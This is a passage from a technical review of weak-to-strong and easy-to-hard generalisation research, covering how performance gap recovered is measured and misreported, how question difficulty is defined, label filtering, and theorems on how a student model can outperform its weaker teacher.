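Using correct labels to decide when to stop training isn't a usable method, because in a hard alignment case there are none to consult. Even where a few exist, using them this way means that the supervision is no longer only weak. A legitimate alternative is to set aside some of the teacher's labels and stop when the student agrees with them best. Burns and colleagues did this for their main language results, as did EleutherAI. But a student that copies its teacher's mistakes also agrees with those labels. On the language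 tasks, stopping by the correct answers gave a PGR about 10 points higher than stopping by the teacher's labels.

Some published figures for performance gap recovered (PGR) depend on using the correct answers to decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues combined this with the extra training on conversations and got a PGR of about 30% to 40% on reward modelling, compared with about 10% for the ordinary procedure. They present the result as an illustration of what an ideal stopping rule might achieve. Supervisors with only weak labels could not count on matching it.

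Part of the apparent improvement from picking the best version can also be luck, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. If ten versions of a student are all 72% accurate, and each is measured with an independent error of about one point, the best-looking one will score about 73.5% on average. This adds nearly 0.08 to PGR when the gap is 20 points, and about 0.77 when it is 2 points. In practice the errors are less independent because all ten versions are scored on the same test, so the real effect is smaller, though not zero. It makes the comparison unfair if researchers pick the student's best version but use the ceiling's last one.

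### What averages over tasks leave out

Burns and colleagues summarised the language results with the median PGR over 22 datasets. The median has an advantage over the mean because one extreme value hardly affects it. If students had a PGR of 0% on 21 datasets and 1,537.5% on the last, the mean would be about 70%.

The median can conceal failures, though. If PGR is 0.8 on 12 of 22 tasks and zero on the other 10, the median is 0.8. The 2023 paper includes curves for every dataset, and says that rewarding the student for confidence had little effect on some datasets and made others worse. But it replaces the datasets' names with random numbers for confidentiality, so readers can see that the method failed on certain tasks but not whether those tasks were about ethics, common sense or the sentiment of tweets. That is a serious omission for anyone who wants to use the method to judge safety.

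Researchers can also average the accuracies first and then calculate a single PGR. This avoids dividing by tiny gaps, but the tasks with the largest gaps then dominate the result. It is also reasonable to leave out tasks without a meaningful gap, as EleutherAI did with the four datasets that left no room for a difference. Ideally, researchers would set the minimum gap before they see the students' scores, since they might otherwise be tempted to exclude the tasks on which their method did badly.

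Another popular summary is the number of tasks on which a method wins. In EleutherAI's experiments, the confidence method beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. Coin tosses would produce at least 16 wins only about 1% of the time. But two tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The five losses must have tended to be larger than the wins. EleutherAI concluded that there was only weak evidence of a benefit on a typical dataset.

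Error ranges help if they include all sources of error. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student's accuracy as 77.5% ± 0.9 points and its PGR as 42.1% ± 4.2 points. The ceiling model scored 89.8%, so the teacher must have scored about 68.6%, a gap of about 21 points. Dividing 0.9 by this gap gives about 4.2%. The PGR range therefore appears to reflect only variation in the student, as though the teacher and ceiling scores were exact. This omission is fairly harmless with a gap this large but would matter a great deal with a gap of 2 points.

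A small difference can look like a finding when no error range is given. In one case reported in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, a student solved 10.0% of 500 competition mathematics problems and its teacher solved 11.6%. The paper takes this as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels is inadequate for difficult reasoning. The difference is eight problems, and the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points. The conclusion may well be right, but this comparison alone is weak support for it.

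### Rare, serious errors

Suppose the test consists of 10,000 programs, of which 50 contain a hidden backdoor. The teacher judges 90% of the programs correctly and the ceiling 98%, including all the backdoors. A student gives the same verdicts as the ceiling except that it approves every program with a backdoor. It scores 97.5%, and its PGR is 94%. Someone who reads only the PGR would conclude that the student is almost as good as a model trained on correct labels, even though it misses all the backdoors, which are the most important flaws to catch.

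PGR treats all errors alike and lets corrections cancel out new errors. In the opening example, the student gained 12 points. It might have corrected 12 of its teacher's errors per 100 items and made no new ones, or corrected 30 and made 18 new ones on items the teacher got right. If the teacher is a person who is reliable about obvious dangers, the second student could be worse to rely on than the teacher, despite its higher score.

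The proportion of positive examples in a test also matters. The 2023 language tests had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whereas dangerous programs would presumably be rare. A model that judges 95% of both safe and dangerous programs correctly would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous programs in a set of 10,000, but it would also raise false alarms on 495 safe ones. About five in six of its alarms would be false, which can't be seen from the 95% accuracy alone.

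A large test doesn't solve the problem unless it contains many serious cases. If a student catches all 50 backdoors in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 backdoors, and it would have to catch them all.

### What to report beside PGR

A study should report the raw accuracies of the teacher, the student and the ceiling for each task, as Le and colleagues do, along with the number of test items. Readers can then calculate PGR and see how large the gap was. The study should also report the untrained student's accuracy, which shows how much of the student's lead over the teacher existed before training.

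The study should repeat the whole experiment with several seeds, training new teachers and ceilings as well as new students. Three seeds are much better than one, but they give only a rough estimate of the variation. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

Researchers can get an error range for PGR by resampling. In each round, they draw test items at random, with replacement, until they have a new test of the original size, pick one of the seeds at random, and recalculate PGR. After several thousand rounds, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is often close to zero or negative in these rounds, they should report the gain in points instead of PGR.

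Readers also need to know how many correct labels the ceiling model was trained on, whether it went through the same extra steps as the student, and which labels the researchers used to decide when to stop training each model. Counting the items that only the teacher or only the student got right would reveal new mistakes that the overall gain hides. If some errors are much worse than others, the study should count the worse ones separately.

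## What "hard" means: difficulty for people, for models and for supervisors

A student's raw accuracy and a well-estimated ceiling show how much it gained on a particular test. How relevant that gain is to hard alignment cases depends partly on what made the test hard. Researchers have sorted questions by school grade, by length, by the number of reasoning steps in the solution and by how often other models fail them. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers choose training data, notes that there is no universally accepted definition of difficulty. The lack of one matters more because these measures mostly disagree with one another.

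### Answering, labelling and judging

A question can be hard in at least three ways:

- It is *hard to answer* if whoever takes the test usually gets it wrong.
- It is *hard to label* if the people who write the answer key can't reliably produce the right answer, even with extra time, special tools or inside knowledge.
- It is *hard to judge* if people who see a proposed answer can't reliably tell whether it is right.

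Someone who multiplies two very large prime numbers can immediately label the product with its factors, although finding them is practically impossible for anyone else. If a stranger supplies the number without the factors, nobody who receives it can label it, but anyone can easily check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

A large program with a hidden backdoor is easy to label for the person who planted the backdoor, but hard to judge for a reviewer who is shown the program with the wrong verdict, "safe". Seeing the verdict doesn't help the reviewer, because when there are only two possible answers and no explanation is given, checking an answer is as hard as finding it.

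Questions that are easy to answer can be hard to label. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find easy but that at least one recent model had got wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote several variants of each question and kept 251 groups in which at least three of four people had solved the original. After checking these groups closely, they discarded 115 because the wording or picture was ambiguous, the answer in the key was wrong, a variant had changed the task, or the question caused problems for the automatic grader.

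Hard alignment cases are hard to label and judge. A question that is hard to answer but easy to check doesn't pose this problem, because developers can let a model search for the answer and reward the model whenever the check succeeds. Yet most experiments sort their questions by how hard they are to answer, whether for schoolchildren, chess players or small models. Their results are relevant to the supervision problem only to the extent that the same questions are also hard for a supervisor to label or judge.

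### Easy questions as training data

Hase and colleagues produced the first strong positive result on easy-to-hard generalisation in large language models. They define hard data as data that people struggle to label correctly, but measure this indirectly, in seven ways. Six are human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument), the number of words in the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is the probability that four smaller models assigned to the correct answer, with a lower probability meaning a harder question. This imitates a supervisor that is weaker than the student.

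Their summary measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

All three scores are accuracies on hard test questions. If a model answers 50% of them correctly without training, 56% after training on easy questions and 58% after training on hard ones, SGR is 0.75. The formula resembles PGR, but it measures improvement over the strong model's own accuracy without training, so it excludes what the model could already do.

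The study's 70% to 100% figure is an SGR. The table gives some of the results behind it, for a 70-billion-parameter model given solved questions in its prompt.

| Questions | Sorted by | Hard questions | SGR, with 95% range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| School science (ARC) | School grade | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school or college | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Number of steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |
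| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | Number of facts to combine | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |

On the school science questions, easy examples clearly did almost as well as hard ones. The evidence from the other three collections is much weaker because their hard test sets were small. For the general knowledge questions, the range includes zero, so the data are compatible with no transfer.

With only an instruction to think step by step, the untrained model solved 4.8% of the full range of school mathematics problems. After reading eight solved problems, it solved 56.2%. It can't have learned much arithmetic from eight problems. Presumably they showed it how to lay out a solution, which an easy problem can do about as well as a hard one. Hase and colleagues tested this explanation on the college science and general knowledge questions, using trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy still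 varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format wasn't the full explanation there. They did not run this control on the mathematics problems, where it was needed most.

Their own explanation is that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has. Training may lead it to answer according to some internal representation of truth, which would work at any level of difficulty. (Experiments with truth probes trained on easy statements test this idea more directly.)

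The study also tested the effect of labelling errors by deliberately corrupting training labels, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, a linear probe trained on the easy questions did better on hard college questions than one trained on the hard questions. Error rates like these are realistic, since experts get at most about 72% of difficult graduate-level science questions right. If supervisors have to choose, they may well do better to collect easy questions with clean labels.

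However, SGR fell as the difficulty gap grew, and even the hardest questions were not hard for experts to label. For example, a physicist can write the answer key for a college physics question that most people can't answer.

### Scoring solutions instead of writing them

Sun and colleagues compared teaching a model to write solutions with teaching it to score them. They found that scoring carried over better from easy competition mathematics problems (levels 1–3) to hard ones (levels 4 and 5).

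The ability to write solutions also carried over fairly well from easy problems. A 34-billion-parameter model trained only on easy problems solved 32.2% of the whole test at the first attempt, compared with 35.4% for the same model trained on all difficulty levels. A vote weighted by a scorer trained on easy problems did better still, and its advantage over an unweighted vote was larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

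This may work because a long solution is made of short steps. A step in a level 5 problem isn't necessarily harder to check than a step in a level 2 problem, so a scorer that has learned to recognise a bad step can apply the same skill many more times. The best scorer in the main experiments learned to assess each step and the final answer. The method is less promising for work that can't be checked one part at a time. For example, two functions in a program can each look correct but create a security flaw when combined.

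The voting experiments also don't include a scorer trained on hard problems. They compare voting with an easy-trained scorer to voting with no scorer, which shows that the scorer helps, but not how much it helps compared with one trained on hard problems.

The results were more modest when the scorer supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy levels but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones. In another, with better training solutions, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy levels and from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the models solved roughly seven more of them in the first experiment and three more in the second. The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its accuracy on validation problems from all five levels. That requires answers to hard problems,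 which the supervisors in this scenario aren't supposed to have.

In programming, a scorer trained on easy problems picked the best of 16 programs for each problem. With this help, a 34-billion-parameter model completely solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when it wrote a single program. On 100 competition problems, it solved three instead of one.

### Difficulty according to thousands of models

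In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about training on easy questions. They ignored human opinions of difficulty and used item response theory, a family of statistical methods. Test designers use these methods to estimate question difficulty and student ability together, and in this paper language models took the place of students.

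The simplest version is the Rasch model. It gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units below, the chance is 12%. Researchers look for the abilities and difficulties that best explain a large table of right and wrong answers. When every model has answered every question, the resulting order of difficulty is simply the order one would get by counting how many models failed each question.

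The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. For each of six datasets, between 4,354 and 5,870 models had taken the test. The datasets cover school science, two levels of mathematics, specialist knowledge, reasoning puzzles and long stories such as murder mysteries. Kordi and colleagues put the questions in each dataset in order of difficulty and cut the list into ten bins of equal size. The order was very stable: a random quarter of the models produced almost exactly the same one. (Many models on the leaderboard are variants of a few originals, though, so thousands of them don't amount to thousands of independent opinions.)

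#### People and models find different questions hard

The bins correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. On the specialist questions, the rank correlation between model difficulty and answer length was −0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on the school mathematics problems, but at −0.08 on the competition problems.

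One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The question was in the hardest bin, and both the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got it wrong.

By contrast, a postgraduate question about a method of depositing thin films was in the easiest bin. Few people know the answer, but a model can learn such facts from technical writing.

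School grade is a crude measure of difficulty, which might explain the mismatch. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used real students' results instead, including those of over 300 medical students for each question from a US licensing examination. The questions that models got wrong were still a poor match for the ones that students got wrong. Models did better when asked to predict what students would find hard, but their predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results. Developers therefore can't simply ask a model which problems its supervisors will be able to handle.

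People and models agree much more about difficulty when the tasks differ enormously. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time a person needs for a task as a proxy for its difficulty. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used models' successes and failures to estimate the difficulty of METR's 170 tasks, which range from single steps on a computer to research engineering. These estimates accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the time people needed. But *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) made a similar comparison on 1,676 tasks and found a rank correlation of only 0.42.

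The range of tasks probably explains some of this. Height is a good guide to age among all children, but a poor one within a single school class. The competition mathematics problems that Kordi and colleagues used all came from level 5, so Sun and colleagues would have classed them all as hard.

#### Transfer fades with distance

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They tested each model on the other nine bins and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning. Gains shrank with distance from the training bin, and far enough away, accuracy often fell below what it was before fine-tuning.

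On the specialist questions, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but their performance fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty range onwards. Training on hard questions did not fix this, and on the reasoning puzzles it made models worse at easy puzzles. School mathematics was a partial exception, with moderate transfer in the Qwen models but almost none in the Llama models.

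### Why the results disagree

Kordi and colleagues think their findings disagree with earlier work partly because of how difficulty was measured. If third-grade questions are spread across all ten difficulty bins, training on them includes questions that are hard for models, so a model can score well on college questions without much easy-to-hard generalisation.

This explanation is reasonable, but it can't be the only one, because SGR remained high when Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by how badly smaller models did on them. Besides, human difficulty is the more relevant kind if the supervisors are people, who need to know whether training on questions they can label will help with questions they can't. If the questions they can label happen to include many that are hard for models, that works in their favour.

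The baseline is at least as important. Kordi and colleagues report the number of points gained over the untrained model, with no comparison to a model trained on other questions from the same bin. On school science, fine-tuning on any one bin produced almost no gain on any other. Easy questions may have taught the models nothing useful about hard ones, or perhaps no training set of that size would have helped. Kordi and colleagues' models had already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly used a model that hadn't, and so had more to gain from a few examples. An SGR of 90% and a gain of half a point can describe the same result if training on hard examples would have added only slightly more than half a point.

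Each school science bin also had only 117 questions, so the standard error of a single score could be as high as 4.6 points. The specialist dataset, with about 1,200 questions per bin, provides firmer evidence that transfer fades.

#### The training method

Hase and colleagues used methods that change a model little, and even their fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Kordi and colleagues adjusted every parameter and went through the training questions five times, which could make a model lose more of the abilities it already had. When they fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with the competition mathematics problems, every model got worse, so they switched to correct solutions that the models had written themselves. A model can therefore score lower after fine-tuning because of the style of the training text, not just its difficulty.

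Studies of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers disagree similarly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that easy and medium problems gave the largest and steadiest improvements, while very hard ones could damage existing abilities. A model that never solves a problem has no successful attempt to learn from. But *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that training on easy problems can perfect a model's performance on familiar problems and leave its success on harder ones near zero, while training on hard problems improves results across the test.

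*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) partly reconciles these findings. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what a model could do, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easy ones. Where the model was already good, this forgetting could hide the gain. Mixing easy and hard problems may be safest, since in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students that learned from a teacher's feedback on their own attempts generally did worse when they practised on only very easy or only very hard problems than when they practised on a varied set.

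#### The size of the gap

The evidence agrees that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty widens. Hase and colleagues mostly compared easy questions with hard ones, and saw weaker transfer when they widened the gap to third-grade and college questions. Kordi and colleagues used ten levels of difficulty and saw transfer weaken further. But the levels only rank questions by difficulty, so a gap of nine levels in one dataset may be smaller than a gap of three in another.

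The baseline and the size of the gap probably explain more than the choice of difficulty measure, but a direct test would be better. This would mean training one model with one method on a single pool of questions, sorted once by human difficulty and once by model difficulty, and reporting the untrained, easy-trained and hard-trained scores for each sorting.

### Filters that select easy questions

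In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers can reduce the errors in a teacher's labels by discarding the labels it is least confident about, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* did in 2024. But a teacher tends to be least confident about hard questions, so the filter removes those too.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured this effect on competition mathematics problems. They had the teacher answer each problem ten times and used the share of answers that agreed as the teacher's confidence. As they raised the confidence required to keep a problem, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale. The share of counting and probability problems also fell, from 10.79% to 4.31%.

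The remaining examples are mostly easy problems with mostly correct labels, and the student trained on them is then tested on the full range of difficulty. This is close to an easy-to-hard experiment, even if the researchers describe it as weak-to-strong.

Filtering can still improve the student considerably. On school mathematics, the teacher scored 74.8%, a student trained on all its labels scored 75.2%, and a student trained on filtered labels scored 80.3%, almost the same as the ceiling. But a stricter filter isn't always better. With DeepSeek models on 5,000 competition problems, the student's accuracy fell from 20.0% to 16.8% when Shi and colleagues raised the required confidence from 30% to 50%. They then had this student label the discarded problems, added back the answers it was confident about, and trained the original model again on the larger set, which raised accuracy to 20.5%.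 The missing hard problems probably explain some of the earlier drop in accuracy, although a stricter filter also leaves fewer problems overall.

*Trust Functions* includes a control that separates the effect of easier questions from that of cleaner labels. The filter favoured easier chess puzzles, so the researchers trained another set of students on puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered set but about as many wrong labels as an unfiltered sample. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

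| Student's parameters | Unfiltered | Unfiltered, same difficulty as filtered | Filtered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7 billion | 22.1 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.0 | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| 8 billion | 33.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 |
| 14 billion | 38.1 | 35.9 | 44.1 |

Easier puzzles account for 2.7 of the 3.3 points that filtering added for the smallest student, and 2.7 of the 8.4 points for the next smallest. The two largest students did slightly worse with easier puzzles alone, so their improvement must have come from something else, such as the cleaner labels. Without this control, a reader couldn't have told how much of each student's improvement came from easier puzzles.

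A filter may itself have to generalise from easy to hard. In the mathematics experiments in *Trust Functions*, the filter learned to recognise the teacher's correct answers on one set of labelled problems and was then applied to a harder set, where about 69% of the answers it kept were right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses weak labels only for questions the strong model can't answer by itself. The method identifies those questions with a predictor, which must also work on harder questions than it learned from.

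Problems can also be filtered by whether the teacher and student agree. *SwS* (2025) reports that a student improved on problems labelled by a generally weaker teacher after the researchers removed those on which the two consistently disagreed. This removes many of the teacher's errors, but presumably also some problems that the teacher got right and the student got wrong, which the student could have learned most from.

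People could filter their own labels by confidence in the same way, but this would help only if the labels they were more confident in were also more accurate. That may not be true on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

### Controls for claims about difficulty

Researchers should sort the questions by several measures of difficulty and report the results for each. At least one measure should come from testing people like those who would do the supervising. These people can label one sample of the questions and judge proposed answers to another, while the researchers count their mistakes against a trusted key. This measures how hard the questions are to label and to judge, which school grade and answer length indicate only roughly.

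The training questions should also come from several levels, with the hard test held fixed. A single comparison of easy and hard can't show whether transfer weakens as the gap between training and test widens. If accuracy on college questions falls steadily as the training questions go from high school to eighth grade to third grade, there is little reason to expect transfer to persist over a larger gap.

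The experiment needs to compare its model with one trained on the same number of hard questions by the same procedure. It also needs a comparison with an untrained model that knows the task format, because otherwise learning the format will look like learning to solve hard problems. If the experiment filters weak labels, it also needs an unfiltered training set of the same size and difficulty.

Finally, somebody has to check the labels of the hard questions in both the training and test sets. Suppose the untrained model scores 40%, the easy-trained model 48% and the hard-trained model 52%, giving an SGR of 0.67. If errors in the hard training labels reduced the hard-trained model's score to 49%, SGR would rise to 0.89, although the easy-trained model had not improved.

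Questions that models fail are especially likely to have faulty labels, because a capable model that answers correctly is marked wrong whenever the answer key is wrong. Kordi and colleagues checked for this and found five mislabelled school mathematics problems in the hardest bin, less than 4% of it, which is too few to explain their results. In the trust filter's chess experiments, a strong chess program checked moves that the answer key counted as wrong and often rated them better than the official solution.

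## How a student can beat its teacher: errors averaged out or knowledge drawn out

A student that knew nothing about the task beforehand can still beat its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random, because they tend to cancel out when the student looks for a pattern across many labels. But a student may also win because it already knew the answers from pretraining and needed the labels only to work out which question to answer. This is called elicitation, and most of the hope for supervising superhuman models depends on it. Both processes raise the student's score, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

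### Two teachers who are right 70% of the time

Suppose a teacher labels photographs of ten species of mushroom as poisonous or edible. Five are poisonous, and all ten are equally common. The student can tell the species apart but has no idea which are poisonous.

A careless teacher knows the right answer for every species but writes down the opposite for a random 30% of the photographs. A mistaken teacher never slips but has the wrong belief about three of the species. Both are right 70% of the time. If the student adopts the majority label for each species, its average accuracy depends on how many labels it gets:

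| Labels per species | Student of the careless teacher | Student of the mistaken teacher |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 70% |

The careless teacher's student gains 28 points even though it knew nothing beforehand about which mushrooms are poisonous. More labels won't help the mistaken teacher's student improve unless it has some other reason to reject them, as it might if its pretraining data included a field guide that correctly described those three species.

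Code reviewers who keep missing the same kinds of flaw resemble the mistaken teacher, so a gain that came only from cancelling random errors is weak evidence of what would happen if a student learned from them.

Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error on the SciQ science questions. They trained weak linear probes on only some of the features in one model's internal representation of each question. The student was a probe that used all the features, so it could reproduce its teacher's answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels that they had randomly flipped until they were as inaccurate as the weak probes' labels, it did much better than the labels it learned from. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a probe that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that probe's original accuracy,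 so it removed the added noise but kept the probe's own mistakes.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved an influential theorem about how large the gain must be. It covers models that predict numbers, and it measures error as the average squared difference from the truth. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. Under certain conditions:

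student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student therefore gains at least as much as it disagrees with its teacher. In the mushroom example, let 1 stand for poisonous and 0 for edible. The careless teacher is off by 1 on 30% of the photographs, so its error is 0.30. The predictions that best fit its labels are 0.7 for each poisonous species and 0.3 for each edible one. Each prediction is 0.3 from the truth, so the student's error is 0.3² = 0.09. The misfit between student and teacher is 0.21, which equals the gain. The mistaken teacher's student can fit every label, so its misfit is zero and it gains nothing.

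The theorem has four conditions:

- *Squared error.* Training and testing both use the average squared difference.
- *A convex class of students.* Blending the predictions of any two possible students, in any proportion, must give another possible student. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- *A perfect fit.* The student must be the one in its class that best fits the teacher's labels across all possible cases, not just a training sample.
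- *A realizable target.* At least one possible student must give the true answer in every case.

None of these conditions requires the student to start with the correct answers. The mushroom student has a realizable target because one of the 1,024 possible labellings of the ten species is correct, but before training it had no information about which one.

Without correct labels, researchers can still check the first two conditions, because they choose the loss and the kind of student, and they can measure the misfit. But they can't check whether the target is realizable. Imagine a perfect teacher whose student can't tell the species apart and so has to give the same prediction for every photograph. The student predicts 0.5, and its misfit is 0.25, higher than the successful student's 0.21. Someone who looked only at the misfit would expect a larger gain, but this student is much worse than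 its teacher.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version that allows for a finite training sample and a target that is only approximately realizable. It adds several error terms to the right-hand side, including one proportional to the square root of the strong ceiling's error. A ceiling error of 0.01 therefore gives a term of order 0.1, which could cancel much of a predicted gain. Measuring the ceiling's error requires correct labels. The gain closely matched the misfit in the paper's experiments on synthetic and real data, where correct labels were available to check this.

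Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the need for a convex class and a realizable target. Removing the convexity requirement matters because the usual classifiers, which output probabilities, don't form a convex class. The paper's inequality compares averages over many training runs, in which both the teacher and the student vary. It has one extra term, which disappears if the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to that student.

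A student that meets this condition acts like an average of many teachers, so mistakes that differ between teachers cancel out, while mistakes they all share remain. Checking the condition wouldn't require correct labels, because it compares the student only with teachers. However, the exact average usually can't be computed, so researchers would have to approximate it by training several teachers and averaging them.

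Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how much a student classifier can improve on its teacher. The student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces this disagreement, so a student that fits its weak labels very closely has little room to improve on them. Researchers can measure the disagreement without correct labels, and a small value can rule out a large gain. A large value doesn't show that the student improved, since it may have become worse.

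### Students that start with no knowledge

Some recent theorems describe students that beat their teachers without any pretraining. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with a fixed random first layer, where training adjusts only the weights that combine that layer's outputs, called random features. The teacher has a limited number of features and learns from perfect data, so its errors come only from its size. The student has infinitely many features but learns only from the teacher's labels.

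The student learns broad patterns in the teacher's labels before it learns fine detail. If the true pattern is broad and the teacher's errors lie mostly in the detail, training can stop after the student has learned most of the pattern but few of the errors. If training continues indefinitely, the student becomes a copy of its teacher. In the best case, the student's error is of the order of the square of the teacher's. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of about 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

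Stopping early can't recover a part of the pattern that was too complex for the teacher to represent. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher learns the main part of the pattern but misses a small, complex part. Even the best student improves on this teacher by at most a constant factor.

The right time to stop training depends on how complex the true pattern is, and the guarantee requires a teacher that can represent all of that pattern. Nobody can verify the stopping time or the teacher's ability without knowing the true pattern. The theorems also rely on an approximation supported by simulations but not proved.

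*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes two ways a student can beat its teacher in linear models. The first depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes a model less likely to fit noise. A student with a well-chosen penalty can beat a teacher with a badly chosen one. The second depends on the student having features from pretraining that suit the task better than the teacher's do. When the teacher had its ideal penalty, the student beat it only if the student's features were good enough. As a control, an experimenter could therefore tune the teacher as carefully as possible before crediting the student with better features. Both the tuning and any direct test of the features require correct labels.

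#### A student no more capable than its teacher

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed every advantage the student might have over its teacher. Both are linear models with the same features and training rule, trained to completion with no regularisation penalty. The teacher learns from noisy examples, and the student then learns from the teacher's predictions on new inputs.

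The student's gain depends on how many labels it gets. If it has at least as many labels as features, only the teacher's weights fit every label. With fewer labels, many sets of weights fit, and training picks the one with the smallest overall size. This tends to preserve the teacher's weights in the directions where the inputs vary most and shrink them elsewhere. The student beats the teacher if this shrinking removes more noise than useful signal. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, noise and signal shrink alike and the student gains nothing.

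In one set of simulations, the models had 400 features and the teacher had learned from 200 examples. The student did worse than its teacher with only a few labels and overtook it at about 17, but its advantage shrank to zero as the number approached 400. In another set, with noisier examples and inputs whose variation was concentrated in fewer directions, the student did better than its teacher with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more.

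An experimenter can count the labels and features and measure how the inputs vary without knowing any correct answers. The theorem also depends on the noise in the teacher's training data and on how the true signal is spread across the features, which the experimenter can't check without them. Equal capacity is also not always enough. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the two models different random features, the student needed more features than its teacher to beat it.

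Something similar happens in real neural networks. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) trained image classifiers on the predictions of teachers with the same architecture. The students outperformed their teachers by a wider margin when more of the teachers' training labels were corrupted.

### Theories that give pretraining the main part

Language models differ from these students because they start with a lot of knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* represents a model as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and pretraining gives the student a starting direction near the true one. Training on weak labels then moves the student closer to the true direction until the teacher's bias stops it. The proof covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the true direction, depending on the type of network,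 though simulated students succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees. Checking how close a student starts would require knowing the true direction.

The paper's tests covered 154 checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another. The researchers trained a linear layer on top of each checkpoint for reward modelling, using labels from one-billion-parameter teachers. For roughly the first 15 checkpoints of the Pythia model, the student essentially failed to beat its teacher. In one comparison, the accuracy of a linear probe on each checkpoint accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance.

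This is good evidence that language models need pretraining for the effect, but not that the pretrained model already knew the answers. Averaging out errors also requires some knowledge. The mushroom student can cancel out its teacher's errors only because it can tell the species apart, and an early checkpoint may fail because it can't yet make the equivalent distinctions. The paper acknowledges that gains can occur without pretraining in other theoretical settings, but argues that pretraining is central for language models.

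*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn a task from weak labels by drawing on pretrained features. Pretraining narrows the directions that could matter for each task to a small set, but does not identify the one that does. The number of training examples the network needs then depends on the size of that set. With 10,000 dimensions in total and 100 in the set, it needs about 1,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Without this narrowing, it would need at least about 10,000.

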